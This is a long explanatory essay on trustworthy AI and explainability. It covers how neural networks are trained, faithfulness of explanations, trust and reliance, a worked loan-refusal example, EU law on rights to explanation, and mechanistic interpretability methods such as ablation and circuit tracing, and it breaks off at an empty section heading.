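# Trustworthy AI and whether complex learned systems can be explained simply

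## Learned systems, explanations and two kinds of reduction

Researchers and regulators call artificial intelligence (AI) trustworthy when people have good reason to rely on it. Much of the difficulty in making AI trustworthy comes from how engineers now build it. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, so when the program does something odd, someone can find the line responsible. A learned system gets its behaviour from numbers that an automatic procedure has fitted to data, and nobody wrote the rules. When such a system turns down a loan or flags a medical scan, people ask why. The philosopher Tim Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, takes an explanation to be, as a first approximation, an answer to such a why-question. Most of the available answers reduce the system, either to its parts or to a few sentences. Engineers and philosophers disagree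 about whether either kind of answer can be true to a system with billions or trillions of numbers.

### How a network gets its behaviour

Most of the learned systems in this dispute are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation built from small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a corresponding number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number. In one common design, it passes on the sum if the sum is above zero, and passes on zero otherwise. If a neuron of this kind has weights 2 and −3, inputs of 4 and 1 give 8 − 3 = 5, so it outputs 5. Inputs of 1 and 1 give 2 − 3 = −1, so it outputs 0.

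Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the raw input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and each later layer takes the outputs of the layer before. The last layer gives the answer, perhaps one score for "cat" and another for "dog". The network's parameters are its weights and a few other adjustable numbers.

Before training, a network's parameters are more or less random and its answers are worthless. Räz describes the standard training method, supervised learning. People collect a dataset of inputs with their correct outputs, such as photographs labelled with the names of the animals they show. A program runs the photographs through the network and measures how far its answers are from the correct ones. The program then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would reduce the error, adjusts them all accordingly, and repeats this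 a very large number of times. The engineers set aside part of the dataset as a test set. If the network correctly names the animals in these photographs, which were not used in training, it has generalised.

Training starts differently for language models such as those behind ChatGPT. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words (a common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness"). Training then adjusts the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting the next token from the ones before it. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it. Further rounds of training use examples of instructions with good responses, and people's ratings of the model's outputs.

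This process never produces a written rule. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that a network that learns to recognise objects can be defined in fewer than 100 lines of code, which students understand perfectly well. They write that neither they nor anyone they know feels able to say how the trained network, with its millions of weights, tells a cat from a dog.

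Models have grown since. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), the Chinese model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of which are used in any one run. Anyone can download the parameters, but a person reading one per second would need almost 90,000 years and would learn very little, because a value such as 0.37 doesn't show what the parameter does. That depends on the numbers that arrive from earlier neurons and on what later neurons do with the result. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei borrows a phrase from Chris Olah, a fellow founder of the AI company Anthropic, who says such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions for training but don't choose the value of each parameter.

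### Full access without understanding

Biologists who fail to understand a cell can usually blame their instruments. People who study neural networks can't, because they know every weight to full precision, can compute the output for any input, and can change any number partway through a calculation and rerun it exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this access to that of a physicist who could see and move every atom at will. Yet, they write, "we understand each individual part; however, we do not understand the system." They call this an example of the pitfalls of reductionism, even though their wider theory defends explaining networks through their internal mechanisms.

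A scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982 helps identify what is missing. Marr held that a full account of any information-processing system has to answer questions at three levels. The computational level concerns what the system works out and why that is the right thing to work out. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr used a cash register as an example. At the computational level it does addition, which is why the order in which items are entered doesn't affect the bill. At the algorithmic level it might add decimal digits and carry the tens, or it might work in binary. At the implementation level, one machine uses cogs and another uses chips.

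We can fully inspect a neural network at the implementation level, where it consists of multiplications and additions on known hardware. We also know at least part of the computational level, because people chose the training objective. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) shows how much we can learn from that objective alone. A system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where commonness should be irrelevant. GPT-4, a model from 2023, fit this prediction. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

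That explains a failure without examining the model's internals, but it doesn't explain how GPT-4 counts when it counts correctly. Keller and Eisenmann add that people have not been able to predict many of the abilities of language models from the objective, training data and architecture. The largest gap is therefore at the algorithmic level. A network's steps come out of training and someone has to discover them, whereas an engineer chose the steps in a cash register.

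Researchers disagree about how large the gap remains. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most single neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood, according to *Media Monitor*'s 2026 summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Both claims could be true, since a person could know what most neurons respond to and still know little about what they do together. Cammarata bases his optimism on experiments that track data flowing through the neurons and test explanations of what they do, rather than on reading rules off the weights.

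### Two practices called reductionist

Critics often call explanations of AI reductionist, and the word covers two practices. An explanation by parts accounts for what a whole does in terms of its components and how they interact. A simplified explanation describes a complicated process briefly and omits some of it.

Suppose a motorway jams every weekday at half past five. A traffic engineer may explain the jam by what individual drivers do: one brakes, the driver behind brakes a little harder a moment later, and the braking grows down the line until somebody stops. The engineer can accept this long explanation by parts and still reject the radio bulletin's "too many cars", because on some days just as many cars get through without stopping. A commuter may prefer the short explanation, because "too many cars after five" is all anyone needs to decide when to leave, and a record of every driver's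 braking would make that useful fact harder to find.

AI has the same two kinds of explanation. Mechanistic interpretability, the research field that looks for the internal parts and steps behind a network's behaviour, offers explanations by parts. A bank that tells an applicant "the model refused you because your income is low" offers a simplified explanation. An objection to one kind need not apply to the other. Someone can doubt that a list of neurons could ever add up to understanding and still accept the bank's sentence. The complaint that the bank's sentence omits most of the calculation doesn't apply to a complete diagram of the network. But a person can only read an account of a trillion-parameter model by its parts if the account leaves most of them out, so in practice it will also be a simplified explanation.

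Philosophers also use "reductionism" for the claim that only the smallest parts of the world are real, and that cars or jams are at best a manner of speaking. The argument here does not depend on that claim. The engineer and the commuter can agree that a jam consists only of vehicles, drivers and road. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise hold that a network's low-level facts fix all its properties, so two networks with the same numbers and the same operations cannot differ in what they compute. People who fully accept this can still disagree about which description of the network to use.

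### Complex systems and Bonini's paradox

A traffic jam is a small example of a complex system. Such a system has many parts that interact nonlinearly, and the whole shows patterns that no part shows by itself. A jam, for instance, can creep backwards along the road while every driver in it is trying to go forwards. Interactions are nonlinear when their effects are out of proportion to their causes or depend on what else is going on. Ten extra cars change nothing on an empty road but may bring a nearly full one to a halt.

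Neural networks fit the description. In the neuron with weights 2 and −3, when the second input is held at 1, raising the first input from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0, but raising it from 4 to 5 increases the output from 5 to 7. The effect of the first input depends on the current values of both inputs, so even in one neuron an input has no fixed contribution. With billions of these dependencies feeding into one another, a person may understand every unit and still be unable to predict what the whole network will do.

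A system with many parts can still have a short description. A gas has a huge number of atoms, yet physicists predict its behaviour from a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Lillicrap and Kording warn against expecting such a short description of brains. Atoms in a gas are interchangeable and keep no record of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They think a trained network resembles a brain in this respect, because it too stores what it has learned from the world as a pattern spread over many connections.

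This general difficulty is called Bonini's paradox, after Charles Bonini, a Stanford business professor who built computer simulations of firms in the 1960s. As a model of a complex system becomes more complete, it becomes harder to understand, until it is as baffling as the system itself. A common illustration is a map at a scale of one to one. For a neural network, the limiting case is a copy of its weights, which reproduces everything the network computes without making the network easier to understand.

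The paradox describes a tendency whose strength varies with the system. Lillicrap and Kording compare noughts and crosses with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows just three rules cannot lose. No one knows of a similar list for Go, where any small set of rules would leave out others that could improve play considerably. They conjecture that a network with broad, human-like abilities is closer to Go, because most of what it stores consists of particulars. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns, and no one could derive these facts from a principle. Writing in 2019, they allowed that someone might find an intermediate language for describing compactly how a trained network works.

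### Faithfulness, and the range over which it holds

If every usable explanation omits something, people need a way to judge whether what remains is true to the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, the degree to which its steps match the model's own. By their definition of explanatory faithfulness, the intermediate values that the explanation gives for each layer should closely match those the model computes there.

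Two clerks who each have to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n illustrate the difference. Anna keeps a running total, so for n = 4 she writes 1, 3, 6, 10. Ben multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result, so he writes 20, then 10. Someone who had seen only Anna's answers might explain them by Ben's method, which would predict every one of them. This explanation would have perfect behavioural faithfulness to Anna but almost no explanatory faithfulness, because she never calculates the 20. It would also be a poor guide to the mistakes she makes when tired.

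If both clerks receive −3, Anna has nothing to add and answers 0, while Ben multiplies −3 by −2, halves the 6 and answers 3. Their answers did match before, but only on the inputs that someone had checked.

For this reason, both definitions refer to a stated range of inputs, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a data distribution. An explanation that fits an image classifier's behaviour on daylight photographs may not hold for photographs taken at night. An explanation that gets the steps right is a better basis for prediction outside the range, just as a correct account of Anna's method would have given the right answer for −3. Such predictions can still be wrong, because a network may process unfamiliar inputs in a way that no one observed during the checks.

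Whether steps match also depends on how finely one describes them. Researchers have trained small networks on modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2) and found that the internal circuits look different from one network to the next. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports a single scheme that describes all these circuits at a more abstract level. An explanation based on that scheme could be right about all the networks, even though a wiring diagram of one would be wrong about the next. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that people can interpret a network only at some chosen scale of precision, and that the right scale depends on what the explanation is for.

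These questions arise mainly for post-hoc explanations, which are produced after training for models that were not built to be understood. Such an explanation is separate from the model, so it can be wrong about the model. The alternative is a readable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow directly. For example, a lender might give two points for a steady job and one for five years at the same address, and approve anyone with three. A refused applicant can redo the whole calculation by hand. Here the explanation is the model itself, so it can't misdescribe the model, although the lender may still refuse people who would have repaid.

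## What trustworthiness requires of an explanation

Even a perfect description of a system may not show whether anyone should trust it. For example, a loan applicant who can recalculate her score by hand knows exactly how the lender came to refuse her. She still doesn't know whether the points system predicts anything, or whether the lender would care if it didn't.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

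*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) distinguishes reliance, trust and trustworthiness, which people confuse in everyday talk. To rely on something is to expect it to keep performing as it has. People rely on a punctual bus, and when it comes late they feel disappointed but not betrayed. Trust adds something to reliance, and philosophers disagree about what. Some propose goodwill, others a commitment or a willingness to take responsibility. A patient who trusts a doctor expects correct diagnoses and also expects the doctor to act in the patient's interest, so carelessness can feel like a betrayal. Trustworthiness is whatever makes a person or thing deserve trust.

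Trust does not always match trustworthiness. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without a medical qualification, and her patients probably trusted her because they had no way of knowing she was unqualified. Prejudice can lead people to withhold trust from someone who deserves it. Trust in a system is warranted when the system deserves it and the person has good reasons for giving it.

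Philosophers dispute whether anyone can trust software in this full sense. Some hold that a program has no intentions or commitments, so people can only rely on it, as they rely on a car. Others say that trust in AI is really trust in the people who design it. The second view fits the case of a loan fairly well, because the applicant relies on the model's estimate but trusts or distrusts the bank.

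An explanation can support reliance on a model by giving people reasons to believe its output. Durán and Pozzi use the example of Mr X, a 23-year-old from Vietnam whom a model classed as low-income despite capital gains of $14,000. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 fall into that class, so the result looks like an error or discrimination. A report on the influence of each input attributed the result mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, and not to his ethnicity or country of origin. This weakens the suspicion of discrimination on those last two grounds, but doesn't show that Mr X really had a low income. Reliance can also be based on testing and sound scientific practice, as in computational reliabilism, which Durán and Pozzi contrast with explanation.

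An explanation can increase trust by giving evidence that the bank is willing to answer for its model. But an explanation alone doesn't improve trustworthiness, because describing a model doesn't change it. Someone has to use the explanation to find and fix a fault. A persuasive explanation of a bad model raises trust without improving trustworthiness, which puts the applicant in the same position as Alemi's patients.

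### One refused loan, four explanations

What makes a good explanation depends largely on who is asking. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the example of a neuroscience professor describing a new finding. A colleague gets the technical details, an undergraduate gets the outline, and the professor's parents get yet another version.

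Suppose Marta asks a bank for a €10,000 loan. A neural network takes in 60 facts about her and estimates a 12% chance that she will fail to repay. The bank refuses anyone above 10% unless a loan officer steps in. Marta moved from abroad last year, so the fields for her credit history are blank. Nobody at the bank knows yet that the network treats blanks much like missed payments, or that the estimate would have been 7% with her real history, which is spotless.

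Marta wants to know what she can do next and whether she has grounds to object. The bank might tell her that the estimate would have been 9% if she had owed €2,000 in card debt instead of €5,000. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, meaning one that gives a change to the inputs, usually the smallest, that would have changed the result. It requires very little faithfulness, since anyone with access to the network can confirm it with two runs, without knowing what happens between input and output. But it would lead Marta to pay back €3,000 when the actual problem is a set of blank fields. To contest the refusal, she also needs to know which data the bank used, since she is the person most likely to notice that her history is missing.

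The loan officer has ten minutes with the file to decide whether to overrule the estimate. A breakdown of Marta's score would help less than a warning that the network performs badly on recent arrivals. That warning comes from test results on many applicants and could not come from analyzing her score alone. A rough account of the network is enough for the officer if it is accurate for the kinds of people who come into the branch and includes the exceptions.

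An auditor looks at thousands of decisions, perhaps to check for discrimination. John Zerilli discusses a case of this kind in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*. A model that predicts reoffending doesn't receive a prisoner's race, but it receives age and criminal history, which correlate with race. An explanation that cites race could predict the scores well and still be wrong about what determined them. Zerilli grants that this explanation would mislead but thinks it valuable anyway, because it reflects a real pattern. Similarly, a bank's model might use postcode, which can stand in for ethnicity. The auditor can establish from outputs alone that refusals fall more heavily on one group, but has to know that the model's use of postcode produces this disparity to tell the bank what to change.

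Auditors also have a reason not to accept the bank's own explanation. Durán and Pozzi warn that a tool for explaining a model may be biased, miss important mechanisms or serve its owner's interests. A second tool used to check the first is open to the same doubts, and so is every tool after it. This regress is less of a problem for behavioural faithfulness, because an auditor with access can run the network on new applications and compare its outputs with the explanation's predictions. It is harder to stop when the explanation makes claims about the network's internal steps.

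The developer needs to know the model's internal steps. After many complaints from recent arrivals, the developer has to find where in the calculation a blank starts to count as something like a missed payment. A second model that gave the same estimates through different steps would reproduce the fault without showing where to repair it. So the developer needs explanatory faithfulness, at least for that part of the network, and can accept a long and ugly explanation to get it.

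### Explaining an output and justifying it

The developer's account would explain Marta's refusal without justifying it. An explanation describes what caused an output, while a justification gives good grounds for accepting it. Sometimes people want only a justification. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* reports a 2022 discussion in which Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard and Boris Babic of the University of Toronto agreed that people place too much value on mechanistic explanations as a source of trust. Babic pointed out that patients take prescribed drugs without knowing the biochemistry because they trust the regulatory process.

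People can also have an accurate explanation and not know how to interpret it. Zerilli recalls a system that linked asthma to recovery from pneumonia. Hospitals treat asthmatic patients with pneumonia more aggressively, which improves their chances, and asthma itself probably offers no protection. A doctor who knew that asthma lowered the system's risk estimate would also need to know about this treatment to see that sending such patients home could be a mistake.

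Zerilli nevertheless argues that a short explanation is often enough for people to assess whether a decision was justified, as it is when people explain their decisions to each other. When a council bans tall buildings, it says that it wants to protect recreational facilities and believes the ban will do so. Residents can dispute those reasons without knowing what happened in the councillors' brains. Brains are at least as opaque as neural networks, so if an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is good enough for a human official, Zerilli sees no general reason to demand more from a machine doing the same job.

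To apply this to machines, Zerilli borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. For example, a player who assumes that a chess program "wants" to win and "knows" the rules can predict its moves far more easily than one who traces the electronics. Zerilli doesn't claim that a network literally has beliefs, and considers the stance justified if it makes the network's outputs easier to predict.

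Zerilli's favourite example is a network that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by whether they contained snow. Stated as a reason, this is "I believe that snow indicates a wolf; there was snow, so I concluded that it was a wolf". Anyone who knows about wolves can see that the reason is bad. The explanation lets a knowledgeable person judge whether the output was justified, even though it doesn't itself justify the output.

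Zerilli's argument requires an explanation to be brief enough for the person to take in and to predict what the system does on other inputs. Accurate predictions are some evidence that the factors it cites really influenced the decision. The explanation does not have to match the system's internal steps, so behavioural faithfulness and brevity are often sufficient. Zerilli limits this claim to judging decisions, and accepts that people need deeper explanations to repair malfunctions or when the short one predicts badly.

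Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, denies that explanations of this kind give a model's reasons. Graff argues that they fit neither of the two main families of views about what it is to explain an action by someone's reasons. On the first, reasons are states that cause or dispose a person to act. But a person who acts for a reason also takes something to count in favour of the action, and it is unclear how a network's causal states could amount to that. On the second, giving someone's reasons means showing why the decision seemed right from that person's point of view. Whoever offers such an explanation should be able to answer further questions about it, and the decision-maker must have recognisable concerns. Graff holds that opaque models and the tools for explaining them meet neither condition. It would be more accurate to call their results causal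 explanations, and calling them reasons could lead users to expect too much of the system and rely on it too heavily.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes Zerilli's starting point, that human and machine decisions are equally opaque. The reasons people give can regulate their later decisions. If a loan officer says "I refuse people with unpaid debts", her colleagues can hold her to it, and she may refuse such people in future partly because she said so. When separate software generates an explanation of a network, that explanation does not influence the network's later decisions in this way.

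These objections leave much of what Zerilli wants intact. "The network responded to snow" identifies the same fault as "the network believed that snow indicates a wolf", and Zerilli allows that explanations can be adequate without mentioning beliefs. The dispute matters more when the applicant asks a follow-up question. If Marta asks why card debt should count against her, the network has no view to report. The bank has to answer from repayment records and its own lending policy, and talk of "the model's reasons" can hide that responsibility.

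### What law and official guidance ask for

In NIST's guidance, which is not law, Phillips and colleagues accept that some AI systems may need no explanation. For those that do, they propose four principles. First, the system should supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. Second, the intended audience should be able to understand the explanation. Third, the explanation should correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works. Fourth, the system should operate only under the conditions its designers intended and when its confidence in its output is high enough. For example, a program built to identify bird species should report that it found no bird when given a photograph of an apple.

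Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that clarity and accuracy are in tension, as Bonini's paradox suggests, and they allow accuracy to be measured differently for different audiences. European law requires both clarity and accuracy in stronger terms.

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain personal data equal weight, but this information suggested that her credit was very good. An expert for the Viennese court thought she should get the formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year to check them against.

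The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in CK's position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court held in February 2025 that this is a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets that standard, and a system's complexity doesn't excuse giving no explanation. The Court added that the Viennese court might find it sufficiently clear to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

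So the explanation must be short and true of the procedure that the company really used. The judgment doesn't specify how closely the explanation must match the procedure. The counterfactual form that the Court suggests is easy to keep short, but it describes what the system would have done with other inputs and leaves the procedure unexplained. Marta's card-debt explanation has this weakness. The Court also requires that people be told which of their data the company used, and this would help her more if it led her to ask about the missing history.

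Companies often object that a fuller explanation would give away trade secrets. Phillips and colleagues treat the risk as real, since someone could piece together a system's inner workings from several explanations. The Court requires the company to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The applicant can then get a short account while an official with more time examines the details.

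The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for credit assessment. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisation using them, such as a bank, to interpret their output. They must also come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". Most of what the instructions must contain concerns the system's behaviour: its intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances that raise risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Even for a large network, a supplier can cover these in a readable document without tracing the network's steps.

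The European Commission's text of *Article 14* covers people like the loan officer. Suppliers must provide high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' limits, interpret their outputs correctly and overrule them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An explanation that only made the officer more comfortable with the 12% estimate would work against this aim.

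The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives people such as the applicant their own right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right applies where no other EU law already grants it. The GDPR provision that CK used covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 could matter most to someone like Marta when a human officer takes the final decision.

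Most of these duties are not yet in force. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the start date for credit assessment and the other uses in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the last main stage as 2 August 2028. The postponed sections include Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 86, which has applied since August 2026, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also postponed, so its present effect is unclear. Meanwhile, refused applicants can use the GDPR.

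The philosophers Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg doubt that the law should grant a general right of this kind. They argue that it is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted, according to a summary in MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* (2025). The European consumer organisation BEUC supports such a right in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), arguing that people can't challenge a decision if they don't know the reason for it. Marta's case lends some support to both views, because she has nothing to contest without an explanation, but the easiest one to provide would point her to the wrong problem.

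### Four requirements and their conflicts

The loan and the legal texts suggest four requirements for an explanation:

- Faithful: it matches the model's outputs, or its steps, wherever the reader's purpose depends on them.
- Understandable: the intended reader can follow it in the time available.
- Usable for the task: it helps the reader do a particular job, such as contesting, overruling, auditing or repairing.
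- Honest about its limits: it makes clear what it omits and over what range of cases someone has checked it.

Faithfulness and understandability are the requirements that conflict most often. The developer can accept an explanation that is somewhat harder to read, and the applicant can do without most of the detail. But an applicant who wants to check the bank's explanation herself needs it to be both detailed and readable.

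Faithfulness can also conflict with usability. The advice about card debt is useful because it picks out one thing Marta can change. A fuller account would include facts she can't change, such as her age, and combinations of inputs that no one could act on.

An explanation that is honest about its limits is harder to understand, because every caveat takes space and attention. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a tornado warning, which omits the evidence behind it because people have to take shelter at once. A loan decision allows more time. The bank could tell Marta that less card debt would have brought her under the limit, that it hasn't tested other changes, and that the network had no credit history for her. The last two points make the explanation slightly longer, but the missing credit history gives her grounds for an appeal.

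## The case for explaining a network by its parts

The bank's developer needs an explanation by parts to find where in the network a blank field starts to count like a missed payment. Supporters of such explanations think they are useful for far more than debugging. They doubt that anyone can confidently predict or explain what a network will do without knowing which internal steps produce its outputs.

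### Why people look for parts

In 1628 the English physician William Harvey argued that blood travels round the body in a circuit. Most doctors then believed the liver kept making new blood and the body kept using it up. Harvey tied a cord round a person's arm tightly enough to close the arteries, and the hand went cold. When he loosened the cord so that it closed only the veins, which lie nearer the surface, the hand swelled with blood. Blood was therefore coming in through the arteries and going out through the veins. Doctors could apply this to injuries Harvey never saw, for example by pressing on the side of a cut artery nearer the heart to slow the bleeding.

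A mechanic whose customer's car won't start may try the battery from a car that does. If the engine now starts, the old battery was probably at fault and needs replacing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes much the same method for neural networks: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals.

They hope this will let people predict behaviour in untested situations. A bank can try its network on a million old applications and still not know how it will treat one unlike any of them. If researchers could list all of a network's components, they might even be able to show that it lacks a particular mechanism. A language model with no mechanism relating to biological weapons, for instance, probably couldn't tell anyone how to make them. Sharkey and colleagues accept that the stronger claims of this sort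 need much better methods than the field has.

Understanding a network's parts could also let developers repair a fault at its source. The bank could retrain its network on more applications from recent arrivals, but that might fix Marta's estimate and leave the fault in place for a divorced applicant whose credit history was in a husband's name. A developer who had found the faulty step could change it for everyone. This works only if the step is separate enough from the rest of the network to change, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that the mechanisms behind different abilities may overlap.

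Networks can also get the right answers for reasons that few people would guess. Image models have identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. The explanation that such a model recognises fins and scales would be plausible but wrong, and on anglers' photographs it would predict the labels just as well as the true one. To tell the two explanations apart, someone has to change the image or the network, for example by painting out the fingers or switching off whatever part of the network responds to them. Sharkey and colleagues admit that researchers in their field have often mistaken hypotheses for conclusions, and that some convincing interpretations later turned out to be false.

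OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that researchers need fewer assumptions about how a model works if they start with its smallest parts. It concedes that this research has so far been less immediately useful than reading the reasoning some models write out before they answer.

Some of the appeal of simple or reductive explanations has little to do with these reasons. In experiments that the psychologist Tania Lombrozo published in 2007, people who had to explain a patient's two symptoms tended to choose one disease over two separate ones, unless the figures they saw made two much more likely. Emily Hopkins, Deena Weisberg and Jordan Taylor found in 2016 that people rated explanations more highly when they included irrelevant information from a more basic science, such as neuroscience in an explanation of behaviour.

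People also overestimate how well they understand things. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write down how the devices worked. In 2016, Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb reported that people claimed to understand a phenomenon better if they had merely heard that scientists understood it.

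These findings may explain why a diagram of neurons convinces readers who couldn't say what any of the neurons do. The diagram may still be right, because people can believe a true explanation for poor reasons. Finding out whether the network works as the diagram shows requires experiments on the network.

### How researchers build such an explanation

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI worked through a small example. They first chose a behaviour, closing a quotation in Python with the matching mark. Text that opens with a double quotation mark must close with a double one, and the same goes for single marks. The researchers gave a language model trained on Python code some text that was still open, and it had to choose between the two marks. The test inputs differed only in the opening mark, so the right answer had to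 depend on that mark.

The next step is to propose components. In an ordinary language model, these might be single neurons, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) defends as a starting point. They might also be features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent the model's activity with a few active features at a time. Gao and colleagues made this step easier by forcing most of the model's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In their sparsest models, about 999 in every 1,000 weights were zero.

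The researchers then looked for the components that mattered by switching off parts of the network to see what changed, a method called ablation. Ablation often means fixing a component at its average value instead of at zero, because later components may rely on the average. The researchers used a program to search for the smallest set of components, called a circuit, that could still do the task with everything else switched off. The circuit for the quotation marks had 12 components and 9 connections, and it did the task almost perfectly. When they instead switched off only the circuits for their tasks, performance collapsed.

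Ablation shows which components matter but not what they do. Near the start of this model, one neuron detects opening marks, giving a positive number for either kind. Another classifies them, giving a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one. Much later in the model, an attention head carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. It gives each earlier token a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the tokens' values. In this circuit, the detector supplies the scores and the classifier supplies the values.

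Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the unfinished text has five tokens. The opening mark gets a score of 10 and the other four get 0. The head raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives about 22,026 for the mark and 1 for each of the others. The mark's weight is 22,026 ÷ 22,030, or more than 99.9%, so the other tokens have little effect on the head's output. If the classifier's value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single mark, the head passes on almost exactly the opening mark's value, and the model writes the same kind of mark.

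Researchers can test this account by copying activity from one input to another. They run the model on text that opens with a single quotation mark and record the classifier's value. Then they run it on text that opens with a double quotation mark and replace the classifier's new value with the recorded one. If the account is right, the model should close the text with a single mark instead of a double one.

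Gao and colleagues used transplants to check their descriptions of the components. They also ran a related test on an ordinary four-layer model, using a sparse model they had trained to mirror it. They shifted the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double towards single, then translated that shift into the ordinary model's activity. The ordinary model's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply.

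After these tests, the researchers could describe how the model detects the opening mark, registers its type, copies the type to the end of the text and writes the matching mark. Someone could have guessed this mechanism without examining the model, since it is the obvious way to do the job, but the tests provide evidence that the model actually uses it.

Understanding a less obvious mechanism allowed the researchers to predict the model's mistakes. In Python, a list inside another list ends with two closing brackets, so the model has to determine whether to write one or two. Gao and colleagues found that it averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two of them among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 tokens give only 0.05. They therefore predicted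 that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. They also made the model write two closing brackets after a simple list by putting stray opening brackets in a comment earlier in the code.

These are favourable cases, because Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple. Studying each one by hand took a researcher about a day. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, so they are unlikely ever to match the best systems. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many single weights have an understandable role in models like these, but not in ordinary ones.

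Ablation can also mislead. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found a circuit of 26 attention heads, some of which copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When they switched off all the main copying heads, the circuit's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. That test alone would suggest that the main copying heads hardly matter.

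Wang and colleagues therefore required a circuit to do the task alone and also to behave like the whole model when researchers switch off the same heads in both. Their circuit passed when they chose the heads at random. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, the gap between circuit and model reached 87% of the model's original preference for the right name, so the explanation was still incomplete.

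The method has also worked, in part, on a commercial model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers traced the steps in a more readable stand-in for the model, then tested them in the model itself. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also had a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step account is true but incomplete. The researchers estimate that their tools gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

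### Why there should be something to find

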